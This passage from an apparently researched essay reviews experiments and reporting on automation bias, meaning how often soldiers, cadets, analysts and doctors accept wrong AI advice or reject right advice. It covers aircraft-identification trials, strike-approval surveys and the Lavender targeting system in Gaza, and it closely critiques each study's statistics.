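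None of these experiments separates fluency from content. A test of fluency alone would need to give reviewers the same claim and the same reasons, once in polished prose and once in clumsy notes. Until someone does that with intelligence reports, the idea that good prose makes reviewers less careful remains an inference. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* makes the related inference that a model writes about every subject in the same voice, so its tone doesn't show where its knowledge runs out, as a human expert's hesitation might.

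AI advice may also make people less willing to admit they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial reason to be accurate. An analyst who would otherwise have reported that the evidence was insufficient might give an answer instead.

### Soldiers, analysts and the missing experiment

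The experiment closest to real intelligence work is a German study, *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025). It tested 29 active-duty soldiers from a master's course in intelligence and security studies, nearly all of whom had no professional experience as analysts. Fourteen used deepCOM, a tool built mainly on a language model, which answers questions with references to its sources, summarises articles and highlights names and places. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search.

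Each soldier had 30 minutes to work with 50 news articles about the sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Only about a third of the articles were directly useful. The soldiers first answered factual questions and then estimated how likely various claims were. Nitzl and colleagues compared the results with those of seven experienced military analysts, who worked without the AI functions and took almost four hours on average.

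The soldiers with the language model scored 18.2 points on the questions and those without it scored 11.5, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Their probability estimates were also closer to the experts'. Unlike the people in the puzzle experiments, the soldiers with the model were no more confident than those without it. The tool helped most on questions with short factual answers, and the two groups did not differ significantly on questions that required an argument.

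Two of the 21 questions were trick questions whose correct answer was "none". One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. DeepCOM got both wrong because it always looks for a passage that could serve as an answer. Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many soldiers copied these errors. The group with the tool did better on 20 of the 21 questions, so it must have outscored the other group on at least one of the trick questions. The soldiers with the tool may have caught the error, or those without it may just have run out of time.

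No known experiment has tested how often intelligence analysts or security professionals catch deliberately wrong advice from a language model. This is the central gap in the evidence, because rules that require a human in the loop assume that trained reviewers catch enough errors to make up for the good advice they reject. Nobody has published how often such reviewers catch a language model's errors or reject its good advice.

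Several studies come near the question without answering it:

- Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial at the US Army Command and General Staff College that compared a staff of 14 students with two students who used AI agents. With one team on each side, such a trial cannot establish an error rate.
- Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reports that language models improved the accuracy of cybersecurity decisions but could also lead to over-reliance and less independent thinking.
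- In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students judged recommendations taken from reports by the Dutch National Cyber Security Center. They tended to disagree more when the label attributed a recommendation to AI. The experiment tested the label and not the quality of a model's advice, but it suggests that technically trained people do not always defer.

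Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied financial analysts at work after the data company FactSet launched an AI platform in 2023. Analysts who adopted it drew on 40% more sources and covered 34% more topics, but their forecast errors rose by 59%. Xue and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the difficulty of combining so much varied information, especially under a heavy workload. If they are right, an aid can make professionals less accurate even when everything it tells them is true, and a reviewer who checked each statement would not catch the problem.

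The study was not a randomised experiment, and adopters may have differed from other analysts in ways that affected their forecasts. However, placebo tests tied the effect to FactSet's AI integration, which makes a general decline in forecasting an unlikely explanation. The German soldiers' tool helped them find facts in a fixed set of articles, whereas the financial analysts had to predict the future, which is closer to what a commander asks of an intelligence staff.

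### Whether reviewers lose their skills

Apart from the study of financial analysts, these experiments observed people only briefly. Over years, regular use could also weaken the skills people need to spot a mistake. The best-known measurement comes from medicine and concerns image-recognition software, not a language model. Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which Shaw and Nave cite, followed doctors at Polish centres that introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

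The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. It also measured how well doctors did the task themselves, not how well they reviewed the AI's suggestions. The two skills overlap, because a doctor who no longer notices growths unaided will also miss those the software fails to mark, which is an error of omission.

There is testimony about military and intelligence staff, but no comparable measurement of how they perform. Admiral Pierre Vandier, NATO's Supreme Allied Commander for Transformation, told Defense One that if you use AI more, you will "use your brain in a different way", and that users need to stay able to criticise what it shows them. A former senior military official who had worked on AI in combat settings said that measures to keep users sharp may not be in place because the models arrived so quickly.

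An intelligence agency could collect such data by giving analysts a few cases each year to do without AI and comparing the results over time. To have a baseline, it would have to start before most of them depend on the tools. New analysts pose a different problem. If a chatbot has always written their first drafts, they may never learn to do the analysis that a reviewer has to check, whereas the doctors in the Polish study had learned to find growths before the software arrived.

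## West Point cadets identifying aircraft with AI advice

Most of the people who followed wrong advice in the puzzle and missile-warning experiments were civilians, and army officers might follow it less often. Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public who had done the same task. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public did.

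The aid, which was not a language model, only labeled aircraft as friendly or hostile, and chance determined whether each label was right.

### One trial from start to finish

Participants first learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They had five practice rounds without a time limit and found out after each one whether they had been right. Ten real trials followed, each with the same steps:

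1. An aircraft appeared, partly hidden, and the participant had 10 or 7 seconds to call it friendly or enemy.
2. A message gave a teammate's identification. The teammate was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or was still in testing.
3. The screen reminded the participant of the first answer, and the participant kept it or changed it.

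In about one trial in nine, the message said that the team could not get through, and the first answer stood.

The first five trials were easier, and a careful participant could see enough to get them right. In the last five, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could fully check the advice. Kahn and colleagues therefore counted errors only in the first five. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it leaves out cases where people lack the evidence to check what they are told, as readers of the false report about the Chinese ship may have.

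The cadets took part in May 2025. All were enrolled in a compulsory course on international relations. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey. The public sample came from a 2022 survey in nine countries. To match the cadets, the researchers kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

### What the percentages are percentages of

The table covers the easier trials in which the advice came from an AI, apart from the practice scores in the first row.

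| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change to the AI's answer when it was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all these trials, including those in which the AI was right. About half the advice was wrong, so the rates roughly double if we count only the trials with wrong advice. A regression on those trials, adjusted for age, sex, practice score, trust in AI and background in AI, predicts 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets made only 20 such errors, so their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 12%.

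Even these higher rates count only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one, so they are not *f*, the probability in the error formula that a reviewer accepts wrong advice. Participants who had already misidentified the aircraft kept their wrong answer when the AI agreed with it, and the totals imply that the researchers counted this as rejecting the advice.

We can estimate *f* by assuming that first answers were as accurate in the real trials as in the practice trials. Of every 100 cadets who got wrong advice, 77 would have started with the right answer, and about 8 of those would have given it up. The other 23 would have been wrong from the start, so about 31 would have ended with the AI's wrong answer. For the public, the total would be about 66. These estimates are rough, since the aircraft in the real trials were partly hidden and first answers were probably worse. They are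 still the figures to compare with the 73% in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, because that figure also includes people who would have been wrong anyway.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure that Goddard and colleagues proposed in 2012. The measure is how often wrong advice overturns an initially correct judgement. Under the same assumption about first answers, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's. This is probably the fairest comparison between the two groups, because it leaves out people who did not start with a right answer.

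### Why the 45% is not a rate of algorithm aversion

Kahn and colleagues call the last row of the table "algorithm aversion". They conclude that both groups rejected right advice equally often, and far more often than they followed wrong advice. The reported numbers cannot support that conclusion. With only two possible answers, right advice contradicted a participant only if the first answer was wrong. Someone who guessed every time would be wrong in half the trials. Since the AI was right in about half the trials, its advice would correct that person in about a quarter of them. Yet the reported share is about 45% of all trials, or some 90% of those with right advice. Unless participants did much worse than guessing, the count must include many trials in which they had already identified the aircraft correctly, received matching advice and kept their answer.

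The true rate at which people rejected correct advice, *r* in the error formula, is therefore unknown for both groups. This matters because a participant who never changed an answer would score perfectly on avoiding automation bias but would also reject every useful correction. The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. They may have been better at recognising bad advice, or they may have stuck to their first answers, which would often have been sensible for people who were usually right.

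It is also unclear how much less often the cadets changed their answers than the public did. The paper's tables give rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, across all trials with advice. Its text gives 6.5% and 11.6%, about half those rates, without explaining the difference. Cadets changed their answers less often in both sets of figures, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

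Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had been through extensive testing and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. For the public, the two rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group, so there is little reason to think that people were deferring to AI in particular.

Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is sensible, since it should usually be more reliable. In this experiment, though, the researchers randomised the accuracy of the advice separately from its description, so the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right and cadets gained nothing by trusting it more. An officer could be misled in the same way if headquarters described a poor system as thoroughly tested.

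The experiment also could not test for errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the aid did not flag it. An aircraft was always on the screen, and the participant always had to identify it.

### Did training make the difference?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits the cadets' results to their education. This is plausible because West Point teaches every cadet about AI and made "The Human and the Machine" its academic theme for 2024–25. The cadets also scored nearly twice as high as the public on a short test of AI knowledge. Kahn and colleagues suggest that training helped but acknowledge that they cannot prove it.

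The study did not randomly assign people to West Point or to its lessons on AI, and the cadets differed from the public in many other ways. They had won places at a selective academy. More of them were men (72% against 43%), and more had a scientific or technical education (59% against 36%). The public answered in the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the cadets answered three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of AI and the average person has learned little about AI since. That is reasonable for the task, but people's expectations of an AI adviser could have changed a lot in that time.

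The largest problem is how well each group could do the task without help. The public got 52% of the practice rounds right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take a teammate's advice, especially if the teammate is well tested, so it is hard to call this over-reliance. Some members of the public may also have been paying little attention, and anyone clicking at random would have changed half of their answers.

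The difference between the groups remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, which is evidence that skill does not explain all of it. However, five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, particularly in a group that was close to guessing, so the adjustment probably removed only part of skill's effect.

The same regression also weakens the training explanation. After controlling for whether participants were cadets or members of the public, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, the regression should have shown some sign of that. However, it could have missed a curved relationship, and military training might help in ways other than teaching people about AI, such as by getting them used to deciding under pressure.

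Experience with a task can help people resist bad advice without special training in AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and members of the public made teaching decisions with AI suggestions. When the AI gave a wrong suggestion without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the others 76%. The two groups did not differ significantly on the same questions without suggestions. They also did not differ significantly when the AI gave only written reasons, but the tutors again did better when it combined reasons with highlighting. It is therefore unclear how explanations affect the tutors' advantage.

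Attitudes to AI may also matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which those who viewed AI more favourably were less likely to correct its mistakes. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public but also more doubtful about its accuracy, so their enthusiasm need not have stopped them from checking its answers. Among the public, people who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. The cadet study's overall index of trust, which combined both kinds of attitude, was almost equal for the two groups and did not predict who followed wrong advice.

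Defense One also describes the cadets as less likely to trust "a mistaken chatbot", but the experiment did not use a chatbot. Participants could check a verdict of "friendly" against the shape of a wing in a few seconds, and the aid gave no reasons that might have persuaded them. The result therefore does not show how cadets would handle a language model that defended a wrong answer in fluent prose. Cadets also do not represent the whole force. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the study and former Pentagon official, told Defense One that their training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

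### A little knowledge of AI

The public sample came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which a journal published in 2024. Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of the nine countries, to test whether people who know more about AI rely on it differently.

Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one score. After receiving AI advice, people with the lowest scores changed their answers about 20% of the time. Those with middling scores did so 25% of the time, and those with the highest scores 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. They interpret the results to mean that complete beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much,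 and only the well informed rely on it about as much as they should.

The curve shows only how often people changed their answers, regardless of whether the advice was right. A fall from 25% to 16% could mean that well-informed people ignored more bad advice or that they ignored more good advice.

Better evidence comes from people who had done badly when practicing the task. Among those with little background in AI, about half of the changes they made on an algorithm's advice corrected a wrong answer, and the rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% of the changes were corrections. This suggests that they were better at telling good advice from bad, which is what a reviewer needs to do. But only 25 of the roughly 9,000 people in the study answered both questions about AI correctly, so the results are least certain for people with the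 most background, the group that matters most for training experts.

People who were better at the task also tended to rely less on the AI. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% of the time for those with a perfect practice score. Teaching operators more about aircraft might therefore reduce their deference to AI as much as teaching them about algorithms. Neither pattern proves that teaching would work, since people who choose to learn about AI may already differ from those who don't.

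A study reported in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* points the other way. It found that people who used ChatGPT generally overestimated how well they had done, and those who knew more about AI overestimated by more. The study looked at people's confidence, not how often they accepted wrong advice, but a reviewer who feels sure of an answer has less reason to check it.

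### Experiments that taught people about AI

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested whether training works, using 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Half spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely. The others read only a short general introduction. All then decided whether to accept ChatGPT's answers to eight maths puzzles. Four of the answers were wrong.

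| | Accepted wrong answers | Rejected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Read the full text | 49% | 37% |
| Read the introduction only | 56% | 19% |

The small drop in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance. The rise in right answers rejected was statistically significant, though with so few students its size is uncertain. Students who had read the full text misjudged about 43% of the answers, and the others misjudged 37.5%. If each group behaved as it did here with a chatbot that was wrong only 10% of the time, the figures would be 38% and 23%. The text seems to have made students more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Puppart and Aru cite earlier experiments in which a short text reduced over-reliance, including one in which it reduced both kinds of error, but they note that those experiments used simulated AI systems instead of a real language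 model.

Peters and Scharlau got a similar result with image classification, where the aid was not a chatbot. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* reports that they gave people AI advice that became worse during the experiment. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

People with longer training can still be misled by wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately added errors to the advice on three cases. These doctors chose the right leading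 diagnosis in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the other half, whose advice had no added errors. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The trial had no untrained doctors, so it does not show how much the training helped, if at all. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so even the flawed advice could have been better than none. It does show that trained doctors, working on problems in their own field, still made more mistakes when a language model gave them bad advice. The same may be true of West Point cadets when the AI system advising them can explain its advice.

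The most encouraging result comes from much younger people. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. There they learned why chatbots make mistakes and practised using one, predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, judging the answer and trying again if it fell short. Two days later, all 116 pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. Some of the researchers' suggested prompts left out important information and tended to produce poor answers. When pupils used one of these, those from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether an answer was correct, and their final work was modestly better.

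The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to their timetables, so the classes may have differed beforehand. The practice may have made this workshop more useful than the Estonian text, but the workshop was also far longer, and the pupils and tasks were different. As at West Point, people's reports of their own knowledge of AI were a poor predictor of how they behaved. An army would learn more about whether its training works by giving trainees some wrong answers to catch than by asking them how well they understand AI.

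## Israeli military personnel and a replica targeting system

An officer who approves a strike must judge whether the target is worth the civilian deaths that may result. Officers may treat a machine's advice differently when making that judgement than when deciding a question of fact, such as whether an aircraft is friendly. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky report two experiments on such strike decisions with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the recommendation came from an AI system than when it came from human intelligence officers.

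Press reports about the war in Gaza had suggested the opposite. Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that they had approved an AI system's targets almost automatically.

### Human officers or a machine

Shandler and colleagues reconstructed the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting. Their abstract does not describe the system as a language model. In their project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers say that survey participants would assess intelligence about a target that came from either AI or human analysts. They wanted to know whether people would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because they worried about AI's limits and who would answer for its mistakes.

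The preference for human officers was strongest when a strike was likely to cause a lot of civilian harm. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, adds that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the two groups, and that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

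The evidence on explanations may be weaker than it sounds. A reader's comment on Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes the paper's figures. By that account, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second showed participants three pieces of source data for each strike. If only the second experiment included explanations, participants were not randomly assigned to receive them, so some other difference between the experiments could have narrowed the gap. The abstract describes aversion as reduced rather than eliminated, which is a more cautious claim than the one in Shereshevsky's essay.

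### Approving a strike and being right about it

The experiments measured how willing people were to approve strikes. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions a correct answer for any scenario, and there is often no answer that everyone would accept when a strike endangers civilians. The laws of war prohibit civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, but as Shereshevsky notes, they leave commanders broad discretion.

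"Aversion" therefore means only that participants approved fewer strikes when the advice came from the system. Without a correct answer, nobody can tell whether they were rejecting good advice. If they believed that the real system made more mistakes than human officers, and they were right, their caution was calibrated reliance. (The West Point study has a similar gap, because its published figures do not reveal how often cadets rejected correct advice.)

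For the same reason, it is unclear whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system recommends 100 strikes, of which 90 are justified and 10 are not. Officers approve 80% of both kinds, so they reject 18 justified strikes and approve 8 unjustified ones. If explanations raise approval to 90% for both kinds, the officers reject 9 justified strikes and approve 9 unjustified ones. Total errors fall from 26 to 18, but the officers approve one more unjustified strike. If an unjustified strike does more than nine times as much harm as a missed justified one, the explanations have made the overall outcome worse.

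Explanations would be more useful if they raised approval of justified strikes and lowered approval of unjustified ones. Shandler and colleagues write that explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations", which may mean that participants became better at telling the two apart. An experiment could confirm this only if it included recommendations that experts had agreed in advance were wrong.

The comparison with human officers also limits what the study can show about automation bias. In another invented example, if people approved 95% of the strikes that human officers recommended and 90% of those that the system recommended, they would show aversion to the system while approving nearly everything it proposed. A relative preference for human advice could therefore coexist with the rubber-stamping that journalists reported from Gaza.

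### What officers said about Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) opens with a 2021 book in which the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, argued for a machine that could process huge amounts of data and generate thousands of potential targets. According to Fortune (2024), the investigation relied on several sources within Israeli intelligence. Assassinations had previously required a thorough assessment that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

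Early in the war, the sources said, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to check why the system had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. In the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduced, one source said that officers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was male. They did this despite knowing that the system erred in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militant groups. SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes another officer as saying, "We didn't go through them one by one".

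The check that these sources described could catch only one kind of mistake. It would stop a strike if Lavender had confused a man with a woman, but not if, to take an invented example, it had marked a man who merely had a militant's relative in his contacts. For errors of the second kind, *f*, the share of wrong advice that reviewers accept, would be close to 1, so total error would stay near the system's own 10% despite the review. According to a passage that another of Schneier's readers quoted, *Black Box Warfare* reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks. If the 10% applied to all of them, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake.

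Nobody has published a comparable error rate for human analysts, so we cannot tell whether the list was less accurate than one analysts would have compiled by hand. They could hardly have compiled such a long list so quickly, though.

In its response to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed the account, stating that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the legal definitions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

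These accounts conflict about what Lavender does, but both could be partly right about the review. The IDF's statement describes what analysts must do, while +972's sources described what they said had happened. Officers in a busy unit could skip an independent examination even if a directive requires it.

Later reporting supports the claim that Lavender makes predictions. A Washington Post investigation, republished in the NZ Herald, describes it as a machine-learning tool that gives a percentage score for how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools the military was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

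Lavender is not known to be a language model, but the Israeli military has reportedly developed one separately. Sylvia (2025), an analyst at the London think tank RUSI, describes a tool similar to ChatGPT that Unit 8200 trained on Arabic conversations it had obtained by surveilling Palestinians. Analysts can ask the tool about particular people.

### The limits that commanders set

Someone has to choose the percentage score at which a person becomes a target, and a lower cut-off produces more targets and usually more mistakes. The 10% error rate would then be partly the result of that choice, which an officer with 20 seconds per name could not change.

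Commanders also decide how many civilians a strike may kill. SiliconANGLE reports that one of the sources told the Guardian the limit for a low-ranking target was 15 to 20. The investigation in the NZ Herald reports that the military appeared to have loosened its limits on civilian casualties. The Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* lists these limits among the methods of warfare that cause civilian harm, alongside weapons and AI systems.

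A rough calculation shows how much the limits could matter. Suppose that each of 100 strikes on low-ranking targets killed 15 bystanders, and that 10 of the targets were civilians whom Lavender had marked by mistake. The strikes would kill 1,510 civilians. Reviewers who blocked all ten mistaken strikes would reduce that by about 11%, to 1,350. A limit of five bystanders per strike, with no improvement in the review, would reduce it to 510. These are not estimates of what happened, because real strikes may have killed fewer people than the limit allowed. But where the limit is this high, most of the civilian deaths come from strikes on people the system identified correctly.

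The Arab Reform Initiative, citing Israeli military data, reports that 83% of the Palestinians killed by May 2025 were civilians. Many of those deaths may have been unrelated to Lavender, but a system that misidentified 10% of its targets could not by itself produce so high a civilian share.

The software still contributes to the harm, because a permissive limit does more damage when there are more targets. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 in a day. At an error rate of 10%, the human process would add about ten wrong names a year and the system five a day. Shereshevsky is more concerned about the correctly identified targets. Armed forces have often refrained from attacking lawful targets, sometimes simply because they lacked the capacity, and faster software removes that restraint without anyone breaking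 the law. Shereshevsky says this argument is theoretical. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the military's use of AI there was more about speed than accuracy.

One remedy Shereshevsky discusses is to presume that a strike is illegal if the target came from such a system and the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Another is to allow these strikes only against high-value targets. Either rule would restrict what officers may approve, regardless of how carefully they review targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that a defender might respond by placing more of its forces among civilians.

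### Air Force cadets and a robot adviser

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) reports an experiment at the US Air Force Academy that tested how far advice can sway people on whose lives to risk. For three months of a military strategy course, 62 cadets worked with an adviser in a simulated command centre. Forty-one of them, chosen at random, had a robot adviser with a humanlike face, and the other 21 had a human adviser. Both kinds of adviser gathered intelligence, validated targets and analysed threats.

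The cadets then chose among five outcomes of an invented war. These ranged from all the soldiers dying and all the civilians living to the reverse. Sacrificing the civilians led to the fewest total deaths. Each cadet first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, and they chose again. Finally, the adviser recommended that they minimise civilian deaths instead, and they chose a third time.

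After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 advised by a human. The other 32 kept their original answers, although some may already have agreed with the advice. When the adviser reversed the recommendation, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answers changed them again, and 16 of the 30 ended up with their original answer.

The cadets followed robot and human advisers at almost identical rates, 49% and 48%, but the groups were so small that the true difference could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. Their written comments about the advisers differed more. Several cadets with a robot questioned its moral judgement, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer". Asking officers whether they trust an AI adviser could therefore give an army a misleading picture of the adviser's influence.

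The experiment cannot show whether the advice improved anyone's choice, because the dilemma had no correct answer. The experiment also had no group that answered three times without advice, and every cadet heard the two recommendations in the same order. By the end, about a third of the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less protective. The second recommendation may have had more effect because it came last, or because it appealed to values many cadets already held.

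The researchers decided what the adviser would recommend, and the study does not identify the robot's advice as the work of a language model.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

Two Australian Army publications report an experiment in which the decisions did have correct answers. The aid was not a language model but an imitation of "vision AI", software that draws a box around an object on a screen and labels it. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes how 81 trainee officers acted as gunners, controlling a remote weapon with a mouse. In each of 12 clips lasting about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared near friendly troops, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. Shooting was correct if the stranger produced a gun and wrong if the stranger produced a camera or phone.

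Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect ones and some had none. In the first round, with 54 trainees, the labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected the footage was too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred it for a second round with 27 different trainees. The labels still made no significant difference. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

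| Label on the screen | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| Incorrect | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |

The paper attributes these figures to only one of its two sets of clips, but they average to the overall accuracy in each round, so they probably cover both sets. With so few trainees, the study could easily have missed an effect of several percentage points.

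When the footage was clear and the label correct, trainees said in 52% of responses that the label had no effect on their decision. That share fell when the footage was blurred, so trainees felt they were using the labels more, even though their accuracy showed no clear benefit. Many also reported that they stopped trusting the labels after seeing the first mistake.

Ignoring the labels was reasonable. When a clip had a label, it was about as likely to be wrong as right, and the researchers had told the trainees that labels could be wrong. Advice that is right half the time is useless for choosing between two options. The experiment therefore cannot show whether trainees would ignore an accurate system, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use one that is right 80% of the time.

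However, the trainees did need help. In one set of clips, the stranger sometimes held an oddly shaped camera. For a stranger in military clothing with an incorrect label, the researchers estimate that trainees decided correctly 94% of the time if the object was a rifle and 32% if it was the camera. In blurred footage, the figures were 87% and 20%. In both cases, they shot most of the people holding cameras. A reliable label could have prevented many of those shots.

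Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude the opposite, describing the trainees as hesitant to fire. They report that, in clear footage, trainees were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have shot. Those numbers contradict the camera results, but they are consistent with them if 96% is the share of decisions to hold fire that were right and 69% is the share of shots that were right. On that reading, almost a third of the shots hit someone who posed no threat, and the trainees were too quick to fire.

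In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues show that soldiers do not always take notice of military AI. They point out that both optimists and pessimists about the technology assume that soldiers will. An army that buys an accurate system may gain nothing from it if soldiers trust only what they see for themselves, and the camera clips show that soldiers can badly misjudge what they see.

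### Why experiments and wartime accounts disagree

The officers in Gaza may have deferred to their commanders more than to a machine. According to +972, the army had approved the use of Lavender's lists and did not require anyone to check them, so an officer who approved a name in 20 seconds was following the army's policy. Participants in the Israeli experiments had no commander who had already endorsed the system. Presumably no one had told them how many civilian deaths were acceptable either, so they would have had to weigh the harm themselves. That may be why they were most reluctant when the expected harm was high, while officers in Gaza reportedly approved strikes that could kill 15 or more bystanders.

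Feelings about the enemy could also have affected how many strikes were approved. According to the reader who described the figures in *Black Box Warfare*, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. If people in units at war in late 2023 had a stronger desire for revenge than people answering a survey, they would have approved more recommendations of every kind, including those from human officers.

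People may also rely on a machine to avoid feeling guilty. Dobos and colleagues call this "moral buffering", in which an operator shares the burden of a decision with the system or with the superiors who authorised it. Survey participants had little reason to do this because their answers could not kill anyone. They also knew that researchers would see their answers, and may have been more careful than they would be on a night shift with hundreds of names to approve.

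The wartime accounts also have weaknesses. They come from a few anonymous officers, who may have spoken out because what they saw was unusually bad. Other units may have checked their targets properly, and their officers would have had less reason to contact a journalist.

The military's records could settle much of this. They should show how long officers spent on each name and how many they rejected, both for names from Lavender and for names from human analysts during the same weeks. If officers also approved the analysts' names in 20 seconds, the cause was probably pressure or policy. If they spent an hour on those names and rushed only the ones from Lavender, they were deferring to the machine. To measure error rates, which neither the experiments nor the officers' accounts can provide, investigators could take a random sample of approved and rejected names and use all the available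 intelligence to establish who those people were.

The Israeli military is unlikely to release such records, but researchers could test the explanations in an exercise. They would give targeting officers several hundred invented cases, some wrong in ways that the file reveals, and randomly attribute each case to AI or a human analyst. Half the officers would also receive an order stating that headquarters had approved the system and setting a limit on civilian deaths. If that order made officers accept many more of the wrong cases from both sources, the behaviour that +972's sources described would be due more to command than to trust in AI.

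## The Minab school strike and review at high speed

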